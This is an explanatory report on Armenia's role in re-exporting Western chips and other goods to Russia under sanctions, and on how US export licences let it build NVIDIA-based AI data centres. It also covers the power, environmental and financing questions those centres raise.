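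The downturn does not look like a collapse, since the 79 IT companies among Armenia's 1,000 largest taxpayers paid 45.9 billion drams in taxes in the first half of 2024, almost the same as a year earlier. Modex put the sector's share of GDP at 5.7% in 2022 and 7.3% in 2023. More recent estimates from Emerging Europe and AGBU are close to that range, but the definitions differ too much to tell whether the sector has grown or shrunk since. It is also unclear how many relocants remain.

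### How a re-export works

EAEU membership also made it easier to send goods to Russia. A typical re-export of a Western electronic part would go like this:

1. A trading company in Yerevan orders the part from a Western manufacturer or distributor. The seller declares an export to Armenia and may know nothing about a Russian buyer.
2. The part arrives in Armenia, and customs officers record an import.
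3. The trader sells it to a company in Russia. This is a separate payment, so the Western seller and its bank deal only with the Armenian buyer.
4. A truck carries the part through Georgia, the only usable land route from Armenia to Russia. No customs duty is due on goods moving between EAEU members, and there are few checks.

Armenia has not joined the sanctions, so the sale does not break an Armenian embargo. But US export controls also cover re-exports, and the United States can put the trader on its sanctions list.

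### How many chips?

The best-known figures come from a US government document described in *Russia Is Importing Western Weapons Technology, Bypassing Sanctions*, an April 2023 New York Times article. The document carried the seal of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. It stated that Armenia imported 515% more chips and processors from the United States in 2022 than in 2021, and 212% more from the EU, and that it then exported 97% of them to Russia.

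A 515% increase means roughly six times as much as before, which can still be a small amount. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) gives the best indication of the value, covering the four types of chip that Western governments consider most important for Russia's precision-guided weapons. The "transshipment countries", which had sold Russia almost none of these chips before the invasion, together reported exports that peaked at just under $10 million a month in February 2023. Russian customs data show total imports of about $200 million a month in early to mid-2023, mostly from Hong Kong and China. The transshipment countries therefore supplied around 5% of the total at their peak, and Armenia's share would have been smaller.

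*Armenia tops 4th in supply of semiconductors for Russia*, an article in the Azerbaijani outlet Azernews, cites a Bloomberg ranking that placed Armenia fourth among exporters of militarily useful chips to Russia. Armenia's trade could still have been small, because the largest suppliers exported far more. Its dollar value may also understate its military importance, since a missile needs only a few of these chips.

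### The Eurasian roundabout

The evidence on sanctioned goods in general is stronger. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, used monthly export records for more than 5,000 product groups from January 2017 to December 2022. They tested whether EU and UK exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had grown more for sanctioned goods than for other goods. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because demand in these countries was changing for other reasons, including the arrival of the relocants. The study therefore uses a triple difference, which in simplified form is:

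Effect = (change in sanctioned exports to the three countries − change in other exports to them) − (change in sanctioned exports to the rest of the world − change in other exports to it)

The first bracket removes any general rise in the three countries' demand for imports. Subtracting the second bracket removes worldwide changes in demand for the sanctioned products.

Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 30% or so. Direct exports of these goods to Russia fell about 80% more steeply than exports of other goods, while the three countries' own exports of them to Russia rose by an extra 55–75%. Georgia also received many Russian migrants but is outside the EAEU. EU and UK exports there showed no such pattern, so the migrants' own purchases are unlikely to explain the increase.

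The extra exports of sanctioned goods from the EU, UK and US were worth $4.3 billion between March and December 2022, less than 10% of the fall in direct exports to Russia. For some electronics, indirect trade was large enough to replace the lost direct exports. EU and UK exports of computers to the three countries rose from $28 million to $143 million, while direct exports to Russia fell by $49 million.

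Many of the goods may never have reached Armenia. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024), a later version of the study, compared exports recorded by EU countries and the UK with imports recorded by the destination countries. The two figures had been close until 2021. In 2022 and 2023, recorded imports fell short of recorded exports by more than $2 billion a year, probably because goods travelling overland through Russia stayed there. For one category of vehicle parts, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded only 30% of the value that the exporters reported in 2022, compared with 89–110% in earlier years. About half of the unusual trade with the three countries may have disappeared in this way. Armenia's export statistics would not include such goods, even if the paperwork named an Armenian buyer.

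The results are for three countries together, so they do not give Armenia's share. Ito (2026), in *EU’s Export Embargoes on Russia*, is more cautious, finding only "limited evidence" of re-exports. Ito used data up to 2024 to check whether the same products that a country bought from the EU then went on to Russia. But the suspected transit countries were mainly Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Iran, so the study reveals little about Armenia.

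Trade studies of this kind cannot prove that a particular shipment broke sanctions, because one product code can cover both banned and permitted goods, and the records don't identify the companies or the specific item. To prove a violation, investigators need contracts, serial numbers and bank records. In September 2026 a federal court in Austin, Texas, sentenced an Armenian citizen to two years in prison for conspiring to export American technology to Russia illegally, according to BlackSeaNews' *В Техасе осудили гражданина Армении за контрабанду технологий в РФ*.

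### Phones, cars and gold

Chips were only a small part of Armenia's export boom. Armenia's exports to Russia rose from $841 million in 2021 to $3.68 billion in the 12 months to September 2023, according to Tvyal's *Analysis of RA Trade Turnover* (2023). The report estimated that re-exports made up 43% of all Armenian exports. Second-hand cars were an important part of the trade with Russia. The trade-data site OEC puts car exports to Russia at $237 million in 2022, about a tenth of Armenia's exports to Russia that year.

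Phone exports have lasted longer. Phones were Armenia's top export to Russia in 2025, at $789 million, and most came from Vietnam, according to the Armenian investigative site Hetq. In the first half of 2026 Armenia sent Russia 1.27 million phones worth about $400 million, up 38% on a year earlier, according to Nouvelles d'Arménie's *L'Arménie intensifie ses réexportations de téléphones portables vers la Russie* (2026). That was almost a third of all Armenian exports to Russia. The phone importer Mobile Center became Armenia's largest corporate taxpayer. These phones cost about $315 on average, well below the €750 at which EU luxury sanctions on phones begin, so much of the trade may fall outside those sanctions.

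Gold and other precious metals mostly moved the other way, out of Russia. Armenia's exports to the Middle East grew from $983 million to $2.54 billion in 2023, and Tvyal's *55.3 Percent Export Growth or -12.2 Percent Decline?* (2024) attributes most of that growth to re-exports from Russia to the United Arab Emirates. As this trade shrank, Armenia's total exports fell by 52.8% in the first half of 2025, which the finance minister blamed on gold, silver and platinum, according to Pan.am's *Armenian exports drop 53%, domestic goods rise 10%* (2025). Exports to Russia fell by only 6.2% in the same period, as Caucasus Watch's *Armenia Records Steep Decline in Exports, Key Markets Still Dominant* reports. The fall in total exports is therefore not evidence that Armenia stopped supplying Russia with electronics.

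### Sanctions, controls and what remains of the chip trade

The clearest case against an Armenian company involves TACO, an electronics wholesaler that a Russian citizen owned and registered in Yerevan in May 2022. The US Treasury sanctioned it that September for supplying Radioavtomatika, a Russian company that buys foreign components for the defence industry. TACO then changed its name to TAKO, and the Treasury listed it again in April 2023, according to *Armenia's Role in Helping Russia Circumvent Sanctions* (Baghirov, 2023). Baghirov, who relies partly on Azerbaijani media, argues that Armenia's role went far beyond the few companies on the sanctions list. The trade data support this for re-exports in general, but they do not show that the government organised the trade.

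Finance Minister Vahe Hovhannisyan acknowledged that re-exports made up most of the 187% rise in Armenia's exports to Russia in 2022, Azernews reported. He was referring to goods of all kinds and did not concede that they were under sanctions. Armenia also had strong economic reasons not to join the sanctions. Russia accounted for over 35% of its foreign trade in 2023 and the EU for 13%, according to a Euractiv report relayed by Nordot.

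By spring 2023 the United States and the EU were pressing the Armenian government hard to curb re-exports of high-tech goods, according to Azatutyun, the Armenian service of Radio Free Europe. In late May the government announced that exporters would need its permission to send microchips and certain other electronics to Russia.

In August 2026, the central bank added rules requiring banks to screen everyone involved in a transaction, consider the origin of the goods, and stop payments that may be intended to evade sanctions, according to The Moscow Times' *Armenian Banks Tighten Checks on Transactions Linked to Russia Sanctions* (2026). Such checks could reduce rerouting, since Chupilkin and colleagues found that it was weaker for products whose buyers usually rely on bank guarantees, which already involve compliance checks.

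The chip trade through countries like Armenia has probably shrunk since early 2023. Exports from the transshipment countries peaked that February, when the EU restricted the transit through Russia of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The unusual flow of sanctioned goods from the EU to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan began to ease in March. But these figures end in 2023 and do not show how much of Armenia's own chip trade remains. Armenia's total trade with Russia fell by 20.5% in the first seven months of 2026, according to ARKA's *Armenia's foreign trade turnover increased by 1.7% in the first seven months* (2026), but this is a poor guide to the chip trade because Russia had banned many Armenian farm products that spring and phone exports were still rising. Russia also found other suppliers. Its recorded imports of the most sensitive chips were close to $300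 million in December 2023, near the peak of a year earlier.

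## How did Armenia get an AI factory, and what is its government's AI policy?

Armenia got its AI factory because the United States granted export licences for the chips. "AI factory" is NVIDIA's name for a data centre built to train and run AI models. Diaspora founders and Armenian bank loans also mattered, but they would not have been enough without the licences. The data centre opened in the industrial town of Hrazdan in August 2026, with about a twentieth of the power its owner plans for the end of 2027. The government's AI policy has so far consisted mainly of attracting such projects and buying computing power.

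### From 64 chips to 47,000

Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan visited NVIDIA's California offices in 2019, according to PAN.am's *Bloomberg* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg article. Hakob Arshakyan, a founder of Armenia's high-tech ministry, arranged the meeting. NVIDIA opened an office and research centre in Yerevan in 2022, and some of the office's developers came from Moscow. OBC Transeuropa's *Armenia readies itself as emerging global AI hub* credits Rev Lebaredian, an NVIDIA vice-president of Armenian descent, with connecting the company to Pashinyan.

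In October 2022 the United States effectively barred Russia and China from buying advanced AI chips. American officials feared that Russia would get them through Armenia, which was already re-exporting Western electronics. They soon required an export licence for AI chips going to Armenia and more than 40 other countries, according to ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб* (2026). An export licence is the US government's permission to ship a controlled product to a given country and buyer.

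The first licence was for a state project at Yerevan State University. Arshakyan took part in the talks with the Biden administration in 2024, and approval for 64 H100 chips took more than six months. Launching the project took over a year because nobody in Armenia knew how to build such a data centre. The government paid $10 million for the machine, Armenpress reported.

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers and limited chip exports to most of them. It put Armenia in the second tier, along with Israel, Poland and Saudi Arabia, according to OC Media's *US approves Nvidia chip exports for AI supercomputer project in Armenia*. The Trump administration withdrew the rule, but the older licensing requirements largely remain, and big data centres still need American approval.

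Firebird, a San Francisco start-up founded by Razmig Hovaghimian and Alexander Yesayan, applied for its first chips in early 2025 and announced a $500 million data centre that June. On 8 August Armenia and the United States signed their memorandum on AI and semiconductors in Washington. Firebird's first licence became public in November. In February 2026 US Vice President JD Vance visited Yerevan and announced approval for another 41,000 GB300 chips, as Armenpress reported in *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject*.

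The two Firebird approvals cover about 47,000 chips, more than 700 times as many as the university received. ServerNews notes that this is over twice the number approved for Humain, a much richer Saudi company. The approvals cover only about two-thirds of the 70,000 chips in Firebird's current plan. Some of those will be from NVIDIA's newer Rubin generation, which neither announcement mentioned, so Firebird will probably need at least one more licence.

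### Were the chips part of a peace deal?

The August 2025 memorandum came from the Washington summit where Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled a peace treaty. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people involved in the talks, reported that American negotiators had promised Armenia more NVIDIA chips to help secure that agreement. Bloomberg later published a similar account. The Journal also cited a June 2025 document in which the team of Steve Witkoff, a US special envoy, proposed export licences for Firebird as part of the peace process, according to Armenpress' *Pashinyan has clear public mandate to establish peace with Azerbaijan*. *US Promised Armenia Nvidia Chips as Part of Azerbaijan Peace Deal* (Ostiller, 2026) reports that the American ambassador in Yerevan lobbied the Commerce Department in person.

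The order of events fits this account. Firebird had asked for about 6,000 chips, and the United States agreed to tens of thousands more only after the summit. But Firebird filed its first application before Witkoff's team wrote its document, so a smaller data centre might have gone ahead anyway. The reports also don't show that Armenia would have refused to initial the treaty without the chips. The negotiators described the chips as an inducement, but Pashinyan's spokesperson told the Journal that voters had given the government a clear mandate for peace, and called the memorandum one of the "peace dividends".

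Azerbaijan's gains were mostly political. The United States suspended a restriction on aid to Azerbaijan, and the international body mediating the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict closed, as Azerbaijan had long demanded. JAMnews' *Armenia is building AI factory with Nvidia chips* reports that a US–Azerbaijani charter signed in February 2026 also mentions AI data centres but does not specify companies, sums or dates. An Azerbaijani presidential aide told the Journal that his country had needed no economic incentive.

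*The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips* (2026) notes that nobody has published the licence conditions or explained what happens to the approval if the peace agreement fails. The treaty was still unsigned that September. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had to accept explicit limits on Chinese access before they received licences, and Armenia probably accepted something similar. Hovaghimian told Bloomberg that Firebird had "figured out the [export] standards" and would keep to them in other countries, which suggests that the requirements are detailed.

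Such conditions would have to guard against someone moving the chips to Russia and against a banned user renting them over the internet. Inspectors can count chips in a single building much more easily than they can trace small components through trading companies. Remote use is harder to check, because the person who signs the contract may be acting for someone else.

### What is running at Hrazdan

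Firebird opened its first building on 8 August 2026. *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* (Constantin, 2026) gives the building's specification as 6,144 NVIDIA B200 chips and 15 megawatts (MW) of power. NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia* describes a plan for more than 70,000 chips and 300 MW in Armenia by the end of 2027. To meet it, Firebird needs about 11 times as many chips and 20 times as much power. The plan allows 4.3 kilowatts per chip, against 2.4 now, probably because newer chips need more electricity.

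Even the figures for the first building are uncertain. Two months before the opening, *Armenia as a Global AI Hub* (2026), from Armenia's Ministry of High-Tech Industry, put the building's power at 18 MW. The technology site TECHi suggests that one figure may cover only the computers and the other the whole site, but Firebird has not explained the difference, according to ARKA's *TECHi* (2026). TECHi also found no published count of the chips in commercial service. The ministry's figure for computing power, 110.6 exaflops, works out at 18 petaflops for each of 6,144 chips, so the ministry probably multiplied a chip's specification by the planned number of chips rather than the number in service.

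Lazaryan gives a much lower figure in the Azatutyun article *Հայաստանում բացվել է Firebird-ի Արհեստական բանականության գործարանը*, writing that the site has "more than a thousand" GPUs. This is probably a slip for "more than six thousand", which differs by one word in Armenian. The ministry, Firebird's website and the reported licence application all give about 6,000.

The targets have also changed, and the reported figures cannot all describe the same plan. In February Firebird promised 50,000 chips during 2026. By September it expected to start building the expansion in 2027, so it will almost certainly miss the 2026 target. JAMnews reports a larger goal of more than 100,000 chips and 400 MW by the end of 2027. Constantin reports a planned second building with 75,000 chips in 125 MW, which would exceed the 70,000 chips on its own while using less than half of the 300 MW.

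The first building went up quickly, in just over six months. But if work on the expansion starts in 2027, Firebird will have at most a year to add 285 MW, 19 times what it has built so far.

### A smaller site at Gagarin

Firebird's AI factory was the second to open in Armenia. A local company, Eleveight AI, had opened a much smaller one in the village of Gagarin on 1 June 2026.

| | Yerevan State University | Eleveight AI, Gagarin | Firebird, Hrazdan |
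|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number of chips | 64 H100 | 512 B300 | 6,144 B200 |
| Power | Not published | 1.2 MW | 15 or 18 MW |
| Reported cost | $10 million | $70 million | $500 million |
| Planned power | None announced | 5 MW, then 35 MW | 300 MW by the end of 2027 |

The details of the Gagarin site come from JAMnews' *Armenia officially opens its first AI factory*. Eleveight has spent about $137,000 per chip and Firebird about $81,000. Eleveight's figure may be higher because it includes buildings and power equipment for later phases, or because its order was smaller. Eleveight planned to invest another $50 million by the end of 2026 and owns solar plants that supply part of its power.

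Eleveight plans to give up to 20% of its computing power to universities, research centres and non-profit projects, according to the high-tech ministry's *Eleveight AI Opens Region's First AI Factory in Gagarin* (2026). That is up to about 100 chips, more than the university's own machine has, and they are several years newer.

### Can Armenia power it?

A site that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. Epress.am's *AI Data Center in Hrazdan Proceeds While Environmental Checks Are Bypassed* puts this at 12–13% of Armenia's electricity consumption, which implies a national total of about 7,000 GWh. The same arithmetic gives the following shares at full load:

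| Power | Electricity a year | Share of current national consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 15 MW (first building) | 131 GWh | 2% |
| 100 MW (original plan) | 876 GWh | 12–13% |
| 300 MW (plan for 2027) | 2,628 GWh | 38% |
| 400 MW (larger target) | 3,504 GWh | 50% |

Firebird's chief technology officer, Harut Martirosyan, gives a similar estimate of roughly 35% for the completed project, according to *What the Firebird AI Data Center Means for Armenia's Environment* (Rogers, 2026). *Armenia's "Stargate"* (Tovmasyan and Abovyan) gives a much lower estimate of 2.5–3% for a 100 MW site. That share would be about right for a site of 20–24 MW, which is closer to what Firebird runs today.

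Martirosyan says that Armenia's electricity surplus can supply the expansion and leave room for another data centre half the size of the second phase. The government is less confident. In June 2025 Pashinyan was sure that Armenia could provide 100 MW, but a year later he told parliament that the country had recently had a large surplus and now had to think about building new power stations, according to Armenpress' *Pashinyan*. Armenia exports about 1,500 GWh a year, considerably less than a 300 MW data centre would need. Power stations sometimes cut output because the lines are full, but nobody has published how much extra electricity they could supply.

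Firebird will depend heavily on nuclear power and natural gas, because solar panels, which produced over 16% of Armenia's electricity in 2025, cannot supply a data centre at night without storage. The gas plant next to the site burns Russian gas, and Russia's state company Gazprom owns part of the plant. A project meant to bring Armenia closer to the United States could therefore make it more dependent on Russia for energy. A sustainability consultant for Firebird told Rogers that the reliance on Russian gas was a concern, though the government was trying to diversify.

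### The environmental objections

In an article written after the first licence became public, Epress.am complained mainly that the project had avoided normal scrutiny. The environment ministry told the outlet that Firebird had filed no environmental impact assessment. There had been no public hearings either. The law on such assessments does not explicitly list AI data centres, although it covers dairy producers and cattle farms. Epress.am also warned that cooling could use almost 1.9 million litres of water a day.

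The concern about water now looks much weaker. Firebird uses a closed loop, which recirculates the same water. Martirosyan puts the requirement at 150 tonnes, about what two Armenians use at home in a year, and says it will not rise with the expansion. This is the company's figure, but the ministry also describes a closed loop that needs new water only every few years.

The concern about procedure is stronger. The environment ministry told Rogers that Firebird submitted an assessment for the expansion on 19 May 2026 and withdrew it on 19 June. The company says that permitting is still under way and promises to publish its carbon emissions every year. Local environmental activists mostly support the project, but they learned about it from the news and want to help monitor it. An assessment matters much more for the expansion than it did for the first building, because the expansion will need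 much more electricity.

Critics also question the benefit to Hrazdan. Epress.am reported a promise of 50 local jobs, while Tovmasyan and Abovyan cite about 100 specialists at the site and over 1,000 people in construction. Even 100 permanent jobs would mean $5 million of investment per job.

### Who pays, and who gets the computing power?

Armenian lenders have taken on much of the risk. In March 2026 six financial institutions lent Firebird $300 million, the largest corporate loan in the country's banking history and 60% of the stated cost of the first phase. Another bank, Ameriabank, put in $60 million the same month, according to Data Center Map's *Firebird AI Yerevan*. These lenders will be exposed to losses if Firebird struggles to find customers, especially because chips lose value quickly.

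They could not finance the expansion in the same way. Under the February plan, the whole project would cost $4 billion, about 16% of Armenia's GDP, and later estimates reach $5 billion. The American cloud company CoreWeave has invested in Firebird, and NVIDIA intends to invest an undisclosed amount. Because NVIDIA sells Firebird its chips, its investment would be weaker evidence of demand than a large customer contract. Armenia will also compete for the money with Firebird's projects elsewhere. The company is developing 125 MW in Kazakhstan and wants about 2,000 MW worldwide by the end of 2028.

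The only commercial customer named so far is Perplexity, an American AI search company. Neither the value of its contract nor the amount of computing it has reserved is public, according to ARKA's *Firebird Launches AI Factory in Armenia* (2026).

Firebird has set aside 20% of its capacity for use within Armenia and will sell the rest abroad, mainly to American companies. At the current site, that share is about 1,230 chips, 19 times as many as the university has. Even a small part of that would be a major improvement for laboratories such as YerevaNN.

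The Armenian government has agreed to buy $25 million of computing from Firebird over five years, but this probably won't pay for the whole domestic share. If $5 million a year paid for all 1,230 chips in that share to run continuously, the price would be about $0.46 per chip-hour, far below normal commercial prices. At an illustrative $3 an hour, the same money would rent about 190 chips, or 3% of the site. Armenian companies would have to pay for the rest of the share unless Firebird gave it away. *Nvidia chips in millions for AI factory in Armenia* (Shahrigian, 2025) reports that Firebird asked TUMO, the after-school network, how it would use free computing.

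### Policy by project

The government created the high-tech ministry in 2019 and added artificial intelligence to its name in 2026. It was still using the old name on 8 August, when its new minister, Davit Tadevosyan, met Kazakhstan's AI minister, according to *Minister of High-Tech Industry Davit Tadevosyan receives Deputy Prime Minister* (2026). Tadevosyan's predecessor, Mkhitar Hayrapetyan, wanted to turn Armenia into a "garden of AI factories" and saw the state's job as attracting investors, providing energy and digital networks, training specialists and getting computing power to start-ups.

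Long-term planning has moved more slowly. In 2021 Armenia adopted a digitalization strategy that ran to 2025 and dealt mainly with digital public services and the use of technology in business. The ministry has also drafted an eight-year strategy for the high-tech sector, but it is unclear whether the government has adopted it. In March 2026 a deputy minister said that quick, basic steps should come before long-term strategy. The known measures since then fit that approach, including the memorandum with Eleveight and a programme to encourage businesses to install energy storage.

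The AI Virtual Institute is also at an early stage. In their June 2026 memorandum, the ministry and Eleveight described it as a platform for educational programmes, research teams and professional communities. The high-tech ministry reported that the first deputy minister presented it at the Eurasian Economic Forum at about the same time. The memorandum's published summary gives no budget, staff or opening date, so for now it is a plan for cooperation.

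The state's two largest known AI purchases, the university's machine and the Firebird agreement, total $35 million. Both are for computing power, and neither addresses the low pay in research.

Regulation is less developed than investment. OC Media describes several Armenian laws that support start-ups and train talent, but there is no clear evidence of a law specifically about AI. According to Epress.am, Armenia Enterprise, an investment body founded by the government, supervises Firebird. Armenia Enterprise describes its mission as helping foreign investors with "Armenian bureaucracy", which gives it a conflict of interest if it also has to enforce Firebird's obligations. Tovmasyan and Abovyan note that the public has not seen the details of those obligations, including whether Firebird must reinvest any of its revenue in Armenia.
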